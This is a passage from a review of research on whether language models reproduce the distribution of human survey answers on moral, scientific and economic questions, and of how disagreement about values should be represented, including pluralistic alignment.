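Adding a persona to the prompt hardly changed the results for most items, but it changed them a lot for a few. For example, personas improved both models' predictions of confidence in the United Nations. If personas affect a few items so differently from the rest, an average over five economics questions may mostly reflect which five the researchers chose. The 31 items include confidence in banks and worry about losing a job, but none come from the survey's sections on ethical values or science, so they can't test the hypothesis directly.

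Morris and Leff (2026) tested GPT-5.2, the newest model in these comparisons, in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of people and therefore has a commercial interest in simulated respondents failing. Verasight surveyed 2,000 American adults and had GPT-5.2 answer the same questions in the role of each respondent, based on traits including their 2024 vote.

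The model's estimates of the share of people choosing each option were off by an average of 14.5 percentage points across 52 single-answer questions. Since these questions had 305 options, this corresponds to an average total variation distance of about 0.43, similar to that of the post-trained models that emulated Americans' answers on inequality. The average error per option was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 points for health care. Part of that gap could come from the number of options, because the same total variation distance produces a smaller error per option when a question has more options.

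Economic questions had some of the smallest and some of the largest errors. GPT-5.2 missed the response shares by only 3.4 points on whether capitalism is working for the average American, but by 29 points on whether workers who know how to use AI are less likely to lose their jobs. One of the few questions with a smaller error than the capitalism one was the partly moral question of whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests (2.5 points).

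Verasight also publishes the answers to individual questions, so readers can check some of the failures. It reports that 43 percent of people chose "somewhat important" when asked how important an undergraduate degree is in the job market, while every simulated respondent chose it, whatever their age, income or party. The total variation distance between the human and simulated answers is 0.57, compared with 0.26 for a uniform baseline.

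None of these comparisons asked a model to estimate the response distribution directly, although this often works better than emulating people with personas. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 American policy questions with GPT-4o-mini. Direct estimates were closer to people's answers in 77 percent of 1,680 combinations of question and demographic group, and they reduced the average Wasserstein distance by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking of morality, science and economics based on personas may therefore not hold for direct estimates.

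### What each comparison implies for the ranking

The table compares each result with the hypothesis that morality and science are easier to match than economics.

| Study | Order of subjects, easiest first | Bearing on the hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pothugunta and Lalor | Science and ethics about equal, then economics | Weak support | About five questions each on science and economics |
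| Wang and colleagues | Religion first; work and inequality ahead of environment; family varies by model | Contradicts it for science, mixed for morality | Only approximate matches for the three subjects; weak baseline |
| Malone and colleagues | Religion, then philosophy and science, then economics | Weak support; by gain from personal information, economics is ahead of science | Small models; differences within the margin of error |
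| Qi and colleagues | Abortion first for two models, capitalism first for one, a tie for one | No clear support | Subject, country, options and personas all vary together |
| Qu and Wang | Voting ahead of environment or growth by kappa, slightly behind by accuracy | None | One old model; one question mixes two subjects |
| Taday Morocho and colleagues | No ranking | None | No items from the sections on ethics or science |
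| Morris and Leff | Politics ahead of health care; economic questions at both extremes | Contradicts the idea that economic questions are uniformly hard | No separate scores for the three subjects; commercial interest |

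## Why some subjects may be easier to match than others

Existing comparisons don't produce a stable ranking of morality, science and economics. There are still plausible reasons to expect economics to be harder to match, and researchers can test them without settling the ranking first. The reasons concern how much people agree, how often they write their judgments down, how quickly opinion changes, how much experts differ from the public, how much an answer depends on personal circumstances, and how strongly it correlates with a person's other beliefs.

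### Agreement among people

Suppose a model always puts 90 percent on the answer that most people give to a yes-or-no question. The total variation distance between its answers and theirs is 0 where people split 90 to 10, and 0.35 where they split 55 to 45. If data sets on morality contain more items that people agree on, such a model will score better on morality than on other subjects, even though it follows the same rule for all of them.

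A vaguer model does worse where people agree more. If it always puts 60 percent on the majority answer, it misses by 0.30 where people split 90 to 10 and by only 0.05 where they split 55 to 45. Scoring against the uniform baseline doesn't remove the effect of agreement either. That baseline misses by 0.40 on the 90–10 item and by 0.05 on the 55–45 item, so the confident model would score 100 on the first and −600 on the second.

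The best evidence on agreement comes from SimBench, in which Hu and colleagues combined 20 data sets on moral dilemmas, gambles, personality, jokes and public opinion. They took up to 500 items from each, 7,167 in all, and compared 45 models' predictions with the answers of all respondents. Another 6,343 test cases cover particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The researchers read base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters and asked post-trained models to state percentages.

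Larger models generally did better, with a roughly constant gain for each doubling in size, and size mattered more after post-training. The table shows the scores of one model family, Qwen2.5, on a scale where 0 is no better than the uniform baseline and 100 is a perfect match.

| Parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.8 | 8.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
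| Post-trained | −12.0 | 6.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 27.6 |

Scores for post-trained Llama 3.1 models rose from −0.2 with 8 billion parameters to 28.4 with 405 billion, but Gemma 3 did no better with 27 billion than with 12 billion. More reasoning before the answer made little difference, lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and raising o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. The newest models in the test date from April 2025, so current models may well score higher.

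To measure disagreement, Hu and colleagues used normalized entropy,

$$E=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} H(i)\ln H(i),$$

where $H(i)$ is the share of people who choose option $i$ and $K$ is the number of options. It is 0 if everybody gives the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally popular. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47, a 75–25 split 0.81 and a 55–45 split 0.99.

The researchers then compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised the score by up to 40 points on items with strong agreement. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss on the most divided items. In a separate regression, a one-point increase in entropy was associated with a total variation distance 0.245 lower for base models and 0.100 higher for post-trained ones. By that estimate, base models would be about 0.13 closer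 to human answers on an item split 55–45 than on one split 90–10, while post-trained models would be about 0.05 further away.

Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training raised scores by 4.7 points overall, with a loss of 1.7 points from narrower answers and a gain of 6.5 points from everything else, such as better instruction-following. The prompt changed along with the model, so these estimates may partly reflect the new prompt. When the researchers read letter probabilities from post-trained models too, many scores fell far below zero. Gong and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4o-mini directly for a distribution made it less overconfident, so the penalty on items that divide people depends partly on the prompt.

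The base models' good results on divided items may also be partly due to vagueness, since a guess of equal shares scores well on those items too. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a test of 43 models on questions from the American Community Survey, in which the models' answers were more evenly spread than people's. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), correcting models' answers for the order and labels of the options also moves them towards equal shares. A close match on a 55–45 item is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how people divide.

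How much people agree clearly affects the scores, but agreement is a property of individual questions, not of whole subjects. Nearly everyone in the Economics Observatory's small survey wanted secure semiconductor supplies, while people disagree deeply about abortion. The form of the question also matters. The best models in SimBench did better on attitude surveys than on choices between gambles or choices between lives.

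A fair test would compare moral, scientific and economic items with the same level of agreement. If agreement is the whole explanation, economics should be no harder than the other subjects. The regression by Hu and colleagues comes close to such a test, because it holds entropy constant across more than two dozen models. The distances for the Moral Machine dilemmas and for an international survey on attitudes to science differed by only 0.001. The economic task, choosing between gambles, was easier than the dilemmas. Its distance was 0.05 lower, even though each gamble had only about 17 human answers, which adds random error. However, choosing between two lotteries isn't the same as having an opinion on the economy.

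### What people write down

People often write about everyday wrongs in advice columns, online forums and restaurant reviews. A model's training text probably contains thousands of judgments about rude customers and far fewer about whether a windfall tax is efficient. *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025), a review of language models in social research, concludes that models simulate opinion well when people discuss the issue widely online and the prompt gives enough context.

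SimBench's results are loosely consistent with this explanation. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on advanced mathematics. Knowing a lot about the world seems to matter more than solving hard problems, but eight models are too few to separate the effect of knowledge from that of everything else that improves as models grow.

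Another possible explanation is that a model has seen the test items themselves. A model that had only memorized published ratings shouldn't do well on new items, and the results on newly written moral scenarios suggest that memorization explains little of the match with average ratings.

Hu and colleagues make a similar argument for SimBench. Most of their data come from files that programs for collecting web text can't read as prose, and the best models score only about 60 on OpinionQA, the collection of Pew polls most likely to appear in training text. This rules out perfect recall but not partial recall, since Pew also describes its results in ordinary articles. Training on a question's answers does seem to help. *Probable but Not Valid* describes a model that Kim and Lee trained further on the General Social Survey. The model predicted missing answers well but did less well on questions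 that had never been in the survey.

The amount of text on a subject is a weak explanation for how well models match opinion on it, because people also write a lot about prices, wages and taxes. It matters more whether the writers resemble the public. Angry customers may write more reviews than satisfied ones, and economists and journalists write much of the text on economic policy. More text could even make a model match public opinion less closely if it comes from an unusual group.

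Olmo would be a good model for a test because its developers publish the training text. Researchers could count how often the text discusses each topic, then write new moral, scientific and economic items on common and rare topics. If the amount of discussion explains the results, common economic topics should be as easy to match as common moral ones. If the model did well because it had memorized test items, it should lose that advantage on all the new items, however common the topic.

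### How quickly opinion changes

A model's training text ends at some date, but opinion keeps changing. Suppose support for assisted dying rises by one percentage point a year, while the share of people who say that prices are rising fast grows by two points a month. A model that matched both figures exactly 18 months ago would now be off by 36 points on prices and by 1.5 points on assisted dying, which is less than the sampling error of a typical poll.

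The problem does affect economic perceptions. Without recent prices in its prompt, the GPT-3.5 version tested by Anesti and colleagues put British inflation far below the public's estimate. There is much less evidence that moral questions are free of the problem. SimBench can't provide that evidence, because its data sets are snapshots and Hu and colleagues did not track changes in opinion.

Some moral opinions change quickly, as American views on same-sex marriage did within a generation, while some economic opinions, such as whether the rich should pay more tax, rarely shift much from one month to the next. So the distinction is between perceptions of current conditions and more settled values, and economics includes both kinds of question. The problem is also fairly easy to fix, since adding recent price rises to the prompt brought GPT-3.5's average close to the public's.

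Researchers can use surveys that repeat the same wording every year to test whether outdated information makes some subjects harder to match. If it does, a model's errors should start to grow after its training text ends, and grow faster for perceived inflation than for moral approval. Including recent news in the prompt should then remove most of that growth. Differences in how much people agree on a topic or how often they discuss it wouldn't produce a change at that date.

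### The pull towards experts

Developers reward assistants for correct answers, which could pull a model's answers towards what experts think even when it is supposed to imitate the public. If a share $e$ of experts and a share $p$ of the public accept a statement, and the model moves a fraction $w$ of the way from the public to the experts, it predicts

$$m=p+w(e-p),$$

and its total variation distance from the public is $w|e-p|$. The same pull therefore costs more where the expert–public gap is wide. In the table, all shares are invented and $w$ is 0.5.

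| Statement | Experts | Public | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination protects against measles | 98% | 88% | 93% | 0.05 |
| A cap on rents reduces the supply of housing | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |

The model treats both statements the same way, but its error is six times as large on rents. Sapienza and Zingales found an average gap of 35 points between economists and Americans, which would produce an error of about 0.18. A pull this large is realistic, since GPT-4o's simulated Americans were about halfway between the public's average answer and the scientific consensus on one of the climate questions.

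It is less clear that post-training causes the pull. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models and found neither better for every purpose. A base model could also lean towards economists' views, because economists wrote much of its training text about economics.

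A stronger objection is that post-training also shifts answers to moral questions towards what developers find acceptable. Lyman and colleagues cite guidelines for one safety data set that call for caution even with accurate statistics about disadvantaged groups. In SimBench, even the best models often did worse than the uniform baseline on questionnaires about conspiracy theories and Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others. If many people admit that they would flatter someone important to get ahead, and post-training makes the model's simulated people deny it, the error can be as large as on rent control. The pattern has exceptions, such as GPT-4.1's score of 61.9 on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism.

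To find the cause, researchers could give the same prompt to the base and post-trained versions of a model, using statements with gaps from 0 to 70 points, and calculate $w$ for each version. A higher $w$ after post-training would support the idea that post-training creates the pull, while an equal $w$ would point to the training text. They could then prompt the post-trained version to estimate the public's answer. If $w$ drops to nearly zero, the model can estimate public opinion but doesn't express it when it plays a respondent.

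### Circumstances that a persona leaves out

In one of the Pew questions in SimBench, respondents describe their household's financial situation, with answers from living comfortably to not having enough for basic expenses. Two 45-year-old nurses with the same income and education would answer differently if one had paid off her house and the other had debts and supported a sick parent. A persona that lists only age, job, income and education is identical for both, so the model has to give both the same answer probabilities. Both nurses probably agree that stealing a server's tip is wrong, so the missing details matter less for that question.

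Garzón and colleagues' results on retirement and money support this explanation, because longer personas came closer to people's answers. But missing details explain only errors about individuals. If 20 percent of people with the nurses' traits can't make ends meet, a model can state that share correctly without knowing which people they are.

Models also fail to use information they have. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, no language model beat the lookup based on demographic traits, and on the General Social Survey a simple statistical model did better still, with 62.2 percent of answers correct. The lookup and the statistical model had the advantage of learning from real answers, but their results show that personal traits carry more information than the language models extracted. The language models also fell much further behind on the World Values Survey than on the General Social Survey,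 which counts against the view that questions about values are easy to match. However, the World Values Survey items come from many countries, which may have made them harder.

An experiment could test this by adding relevant circumstances, such as debts, rent and a recent job loss, to some personas and an equal number of irrelevant facts to others. If missing circumstances are the cause, only the relevant facts should help, and they should help most with questions about the respondent's own finances. Estimates for the public as a whole shouldn't improve much.

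### Beliefs that go together

People who think that stricter gun laws save lives are more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet. A model given one of these beliefs can therefore predict the other more accurately. This may help more with contested moral views than with economic expectations, because contested moral views often follow party and religion.

Chuang and colleagues tested the idea in *Beyond Demographics*, the study of 64 disputed statements described earlier. They used factor analysis to group statements that the same people tend to accept or reject. The nine groups accounted for 72 percent of the variation in the ratings. The one belief they added to a person's traits was that person's rating of the most typical statement in a group.

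The table shows by how many points this belief reduced the average error on the other statements in the same group, compared with using the traits alone.

| Group of statements | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts and the supernatural | 1.32 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Partisan issues | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
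| Economy | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| All nine groups | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The benefit did not come from simply repeating the rating in the prompt. GPT-4o mini's average error rose only from 1.16 to 1.21 when the prompt also included a reversed version of the statement with the opposite rating. GPT-3.5 also improved when the researchers trained it further on people's ratings of the typical statement instead of putting the rating in the prompt.

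The gains on the supernatural are larger partly because those beliefs are more closely linked. In a factor analysis, each statement has a loading, which is its correlation with the group's shared factor. If nothing else links two statements, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. The typical statement on the supernatural has a loading of 0.79 and the others 0.56 to 0.76, so the expected correlations are about 0.44 to 0.60. For the partisan group, they are only about 0.36 to 0.41.

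In all four models, adding one belief helped more with the economy than with partisan issues. This counts against the idea that politically charged topics are easier to match because they are tied to identity. A belief about gun laws may have added little because the personas already included political leaning, but the personas' traits didn't help much with partisan statements either. Compared with a prompt with no personal information, the traits left GPT-4o mini's error at 1.19, lowered GPT-3.5's by 0.02 and raised Mistral's by 0.07. Only Llama's error fell substantially, from 2.04 to 1.45.

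The economic result is also fragile. The group has only five statements, one of which is about deportations, and Llama's gain is large because its initial predictions were very poor. Even when the prompt included the person's rating of the statement being predicted, Llama was off by 1.06 points on average, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4o mini. All 64 statements are claims of fact, such as that tax cuts always lead to growth. The study therefore shows that models can use links between beliefs, but not that moral beliefs are easier to infer.

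Other evidence suggests that identity is an unreliable cue. Peng and Yang describe research in which models predicted votes well mainly because they were given the voter's party and ideology, and did much worse without them. They also report that simulated opinions on contested topics such as abortion often vary too little within groups. In SimBench, models scored lower when they predicted the answers of specific groups instead of the general population. Scores fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice, 5.0 for political groups and 1.2 for men and women. These losses are probably larger than usual, because Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ.

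Most studies can't test this explanation because, as Libovický points out, they treat answers to different questions as unrelated. A direct test would use pairs of moral questions and pairs of economic questions whose answers are equally correlated among people. The model would be given a person's answer to one question in each pair and predict their answer to the other, with and without the person's party and religion. If the strength of the correlation matters most, accuracy should improve by the same amount in both subjects.

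### Abortion and everyday wrongs

Abortion and stealing a server's tip are both moral topics, but they differ on almost every factor that should make an item easy or hard to match. The table gives rough judgments of these factors for both topics and for two economic items.

| | Stealing a server's tip | Whether abortion should be legal | Whether the rich should pay more tax | How much prices rose last year |
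|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | High | Low | Fairly low | Low |
| Online discussion | Common | Very common | Common | Common |
| Change over time | Slow | Usually slow | Usually slow | Fast |
| Expert answer | None needed | Only on medical facts | Only on the tax's effects | Official inflation rate |
| Personal circumstances | Matter little | Matter somewhat | Matter somewhat | Matter a lot |
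| Link to party and religion | Weak | Strong | Strong with party | Moderate |

The question about abortion has more in common with the one about taxing the rich than with the one about stealing a tip. The two economic questions also differ from each other, mainly in how quickly answers change and how much they depend on what a household buys.

The explanations have different implications for abortion. A post-trained model that exaggerates the majority view will get the distribution of responses badly wrong. But if the persona includes party and religion, which are strong clues to a person's view, abortion could be one of the easier moral topics for predicting individual answers. Models don't always use these clues well, as GPT-4o's poor predictions on abortion law show. With the stolen tip, a model can predict nearly everyone's answer from the majority view alone, so personal information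 adds almost nothing.

Agreement alone is enough to show why differences within morality should be larger than differences between subjects. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on everyday wrongs and 55 to 45 on abortion. The model that always puts 90 percent on the majority answer then misses by 0.05 and 0.35, a difference of 0.30. Now suppose that economics has the same two kinds of item, in different proportions. If a share $a$ of moral items and a share $b$ of economic items have strong agreement, the average errors of the two subjects differ by

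$$|a-b|\times(0.35-0.05).$$

With strong agreement on 60 percent of moral items and 40 percent of economic ones, the average error is 0.17 for morality and 0.23 for economics. This difference of 0.06 is a fifth of the 0.30 difference between abortion and everyday wrongs. The two subjects could differ by 0.30 only if people agreed on every item in one and were divided on every item in the other.

In SimBench, models matched people much more closely on some moral questions than on others. Besides the Moral Machine scenarios about self-driving cars, it includes a few classic dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people to one. With entropy held constant, the models' distance from people was 0.12 lower on the classic dilemmas than on the self-driving cars, which is more than twice the difference between the self-driving cars and the gambles. Philosophers and psychologists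 have written about the classic dilemmas for decades, so familiarity is a likely reason, though the comparison includes only 15 test cases of these dilemmas.

A larger study could measure all six characteristics for several hundred items and use them to predict a model's error on each. It could then add each item's subject as a predictor. If the six characteristics are enough to explain why some subjects are easier to match, knowing whether an item concerns morality, science or economics should improve the predictions very little.

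## What counts as the human answer when people disagree about values

Suppose people rate a doctor's decision to help a dying patient end her life. On a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral), 45 percent choose −4, 45 percent choose +4 and 10 percent choose 0. The mean is 0, so a study that compares only averages would count a model's answer of 0 as a perfect match, even though 90 percent of people chose a rating four points away from it.

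### Choosing a standard

The mean is the single answer with the smallest average squared distance from people's ratings. The median has the smallest average distance, and the most common rating exactly matches the most people. The table shows how three possible answers score on the divided item.

| Model's answer | People who agree | Average distance | Average squared distance | Total variation distance |
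|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 45% | 4.0 | 30.4 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 10% | 3.6 | 14.4 | 0.90 |
| +4 | 45% | 4.0 | 30.4 | 0.55 |

The answer 0 is the best of the three by either measure of distance from people's ratings, but the worst by the number of people who agree with it. Distance is a sensible measure if both camps would see a moderate answer as partly right, as they might on how much to spend on hospices. It makes less sense if both camps would reject the moderate answer.

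The median is also 0 here, but a small shift in opinion can change it abruptly. If six of the ten percent in the middle move to +4, the group at +4 grows to 51 percent and the median jumps from 0 to +4, while the mean rises only to 0.24. The median then doesn't reflect the 45 percent who strongly disapprove, since it would still be +4 if they had all chosen +3.

Two large minorities are tied on the original item, so no view has a majority. If one percent of people switched sides, one camp would lead by 46 to 44 percent. In a survey of 1,000 people, the standard error of such a lead is about three points, so chance could decide which camp appears larger.

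Reporting the full distribution of responses avoids these problems but doesn't give a single answer, which a hospital still needs when it sets a policy on whether its doctors may help. The distribution also doesn't show who holds each view.

Suppose half the public is religious, and 80 percent of religious people choose −4, 10 percent choose 0 and 10 percent choose +4. If the other half has the reverse pattern, the public splits 45, 10 and 45 percent. A model that gave each group the other's answers would have a total variation distance of 0 for the whole public but 0.70 for each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a similar invented example to argue that a good match with a whole population is no evidence of a good match with its parts.

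Comparing a model's answer with the view of the user's own group would catch this error. But a tenth of religious people in the example strongly approve, and a religious doctor also belongs to a profession, a generation and a country. Narrower groups describe her better but contain fewer respondents. Dividing a survey of 1,000 people by six age bands, two genders and five religions gives 60 groups with an average of about 17 people each. In a group of that size, an estimated share of 50 percent has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

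### Which people count

Each of these standards requires choosing a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says the question of whose values a model should follow is important and unaddressed. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) also ask whom a general assistant such as ChatGPT should represent, and leave the choice open.

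For a question about the law, the nation is an obvious choice, because its citizens have to live under the law. An assistant with users everywhere might seem to need the opinion of the world, which can be measured by weighting all people equally or all countries equally. If 80 percent approve in a country of 90 million and 20 percent approve in a country of 10 million, then 74 percent of the people approve, but the average of the two countries' approval rates is 50 percent.

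The views of the people most affected may deserve more weight than those of the general public. On assisted dying, these people include terminally ill patients, their relatives, the doctors who would have to act, and disabled people who fear pressure to die. These groups could disagree with each other as much as the public does. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately give some people more weight. Their example is a model that moderates discussions in an online community, where the views of members who face more harassment than others could count for more.

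Another option is to count only informed people, which would exclude opinions based on factual mistakes. But somebody has to decide what an informed person must know, and people who follow an issue closely may have unusual values. Information may also change few opinions. Sapienza and Zingales found that telling Americans what economists thought hardly affected their answers.

Even professional ethicists, an extreme case of informed people, disagree about cases, principles and whole theories. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist. For each case, such as a patient who refuses treatment, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response satisfied or violated four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also indicated which response she thought was right. The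 program then derived a rule that fitted all her judgments and applied it to new cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice was a prediction of what one particular ethicist would say.

Many philosophers would prefer the judgments people would reach after careful reflection, once their principles fit their views on particular cases. No survey can record these judgments, so nobody can check whether a model predicts them correctly. Even after this reflection, people may still disagree. A person who values the patient's choice above everything and one who thinks doctors must never kill could both hold consistent views.

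Once researchers have chosen the people, they still have to combine their views. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of formulas for this. If $n$ people give a model's reply the ratings $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_n$, its overall score is

$$w_\alpha=\left[\frac{r_1^{1-\alpha}+r_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+r_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how much weight the score gives to the people who like the reply least. At 0, the score is the plain average. At 1, where the formula above doesn't apply, it is the geometric mean. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the lowest rating anyone gives.

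Suppose the people in the divided example rate two replies from 1 to 10. One reply argues for assisted dying. Supporters give it 9, opponents 1 and the undecided 5. The other reply presents both sides. Supporters and opponents both give it 4, and the undecided give it 6.

| | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that takes a side | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Reply that presents both sides | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4 |

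A reply that takes a side scores higher on the plain average, while one that presents both sides scores higher on the other two measures. People's ratings can't settle which $\alpha$ is right, because that is itself a moral question about how much a reply may anger some people to please others.

Sorensen and colleagues point out further problems. If the majority always wins, it can ignore everyone else's interests. A plain average can give too much influence to a few fanatics with extreme ratings. Two people who both give a 9 may not feel equally strongly. Some philosophers reject the approach entirely because they think values such as autonomy and the sanctity of life can't be traded off on a common scale.

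### Three ways to represent disagreement

A model doesn't have to reduce disagreement to one answer. Sorensen and colleagues define three alternatives, which they call Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is some evidence for it, though not conclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. For a question about euthanasia, the model would explain the case for letting a competent patient choose, the case against doctors ever ending a life, and the case for allowing it only in the last weeks of a terminal illness. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

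Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping survey answers and keeping those with a minimum level of support. A threshold of 5 percent would drop a view held by 4 percent of respondents, however well its supporters argue. If too many answers count as reasonable, the model creates false balance by giving weak positions the same space as strong ones. Stating how much support each view has would help, but models are often poor at this.

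A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user specifies. If the user asks about euthanasia from the standpoint of Catholic teaching, the model would argue that deliberately ending an innocent life is wrong even when the patient requests it. If the user asks for a utilitarian view, it would weigh the suffering that an earlier death prevents against the effects on relatives and other patients. Catholics disagree about euthanasia even though Catholic teaching on it is fairly clear, so a model asked to answer as "a Catholic" may reduce them to a stereotype. Developers also have to decide which perspectives the model should refuse to adopt, such as those based on hatred.

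A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over 1,000 runs on the divided item, it would produce about 450 answers condemning euthanasia, 450 approving of it and 100 neutral. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to advise a patient's daughter, who asks once and could get either of two opposing views by chance. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

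Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training usually made models less pluralistic in this last sense. For Llama 2 13B, for instance, the distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers to international survey questions rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect match. This fits later studies, which found that models' answers narrowed.

The three goals can conflict. A reply that describes every reasonable view can't also express each view in proportion to its support unless it includes the percentages. Researchers have also studied the goals unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and classified 29 by the kind of pluralism studied and the people used for comparison. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none examined the range of views within particular countries or social groups. So there is little evidence on whether a model that lists "reasonable" views on euthanasia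 includes those that people in India, for example, consider reasonable.

Developers can train a model directly to present several perspectives. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used several models that each represented a community, and another model to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to do this by itself. The people who design the training still choose which perspectives to reward.

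### From agreement to being right

It is tempting to treat a model that agrees with most people as a reliable moral guide. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. On the items that researchers have tested, the model's judgments match those of most people.
2. The match extends to the question the user is asking now.
3. What most people judge to be right is right, or at least probably right.
4. So the model's answer is probably right.

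The evidence for the first premise is good for average ratings of clear-cut acts and much weaker for hard choices. The second premise is risky, because GPT-4o-mini matched people's ratings almost perfectly until changing a word reversed a scenario's meaning. A contested question may have no large majority to match.

The third premise is philosophical. Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. They can accept the first two premises as ordinary empirical claims, but they deny that a majority can make an act right. Majorities in many past societies accepted slavery, and a realist would say they were mistaken. A realist would also say that at least one camp is wrong on the divided item, and that a rating of 0 isn't more likely to be correct just because it is halfway between the two.

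A realist can still treat agreement as evidence. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Condorcet showed when this works. If each of $n$ people (an odd number) is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If 101 people judge independently and are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time. The majority view is therefore good evidence only if people tend to be right and don't just copy each other, and both assumptions are doubtful for moral questions.

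A model that agrees with the majority adds little to this evidence, because it learned its judgments from what people wrote and so isn't an independent source.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a society or a person. If a society's standards are simply what most of its members think, the third premise is true within that society. The conclusion then holds only relative to that society, since an answer that is right by American standards may be wrong by Egyptian ones. A relativist can instead tie moral truth to a society's deeper commitments, in which case most members could misapply their own standards. On the divided item, a relativist might say that each camp is right by its own standards, or that the society has no standard yet.

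Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval rather than reporting a fact. For them, the third premise expresses a willingness to go along with the majority. Someone can refuse to go along without making a factual error, and can say "most people are wrong about this" to express disagreement. Someone who calls the model right shares the attitude that its answer would express if a person gave it. An expressivist may doubt that a model has attitudes, and therefore that its answer is a moral judgment.

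Only a relativist who equates right and wrong with majority opinion can infer correctness from agreement without a further assumption. A realist has to assume that people are reliable judges, and an expressivist has to endorse following their judgments.

People could also agree with a model because they follow its advice. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* found that the model's advice affected what users thought. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and warns that a model that picks up its users' moral leanings may reinforce them. If people adopt a model's views, a later survey will find closer agreement even though neither has become a better judge.

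Predicting moral opinion also does not require behaving well. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues define moral competence as the ability to act according to moral principles. A model could correctly predict that nearly everyone condemns a certain lie and still tell that lie.

### Facts and values in science and economics

In science, people on both sides of a question often accept the same test. Suppose 40 percent of the public believe that antibiotics cure viral infections. These people expect patients who take the drugs to recover faster, and a clinical trial can show that this doesn't happen. The believers are therefore wrong by a standard they accept themselves. A model can correctly estimate that 40 percent of the public hold this belief and also correctly reject it.

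Sorensen and colleagues' definitions don't separate these two kinds of success. They count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. Nearly everyone can be wrong about a scientific question, so different answers can meet the two conditions.

Economic questions often combine facts with values. Suppose a higher minimum wage would give a million workers an extra $2,000 a year each and put 50,000 others out of work. The total gain is $2 billion. If losing a job is as bad as losing $40,000, the gains and losses cancel out. Someone who puts the harm at $30,000 per job would support the policy and someone who puts it at $60,000 would oppose it, even though they agree on all the facts.

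A third person might put the harm at $60,000 but support the policy because they believe it would eliminate only 20,000 jobs. If research showed that the true number was 50,000, this person would have a reason to switch sides, while the supporter who puts the harm at $30,000 would not. If researchers ask only whether people favor the policy, they record the same "yes" for both. They can't tell from a model that reproduces that "yes" whether it reflects people's values or a factual error.

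It would help to ask people how many jobs they expect the policy to eliminate and, separately, whether they would support it if it eliminated 50,000. Economists' research bears on the first question, but economists have no special authority on the second.

### Rating a model against people and ethicists

Researchers can ask people to judge a model's moral reasoning instead of comparing its verdicts with a survey. In a moral Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's moral statements from a person's, and the machine passes if they can't. A machine could fail this test because its statements are noticeably better. The philosopher Colin Allen and his co-authors therefore proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide whose statements are morally better without having to identify the machine. The machine passes if they rate its statements at least as highly as the person's.

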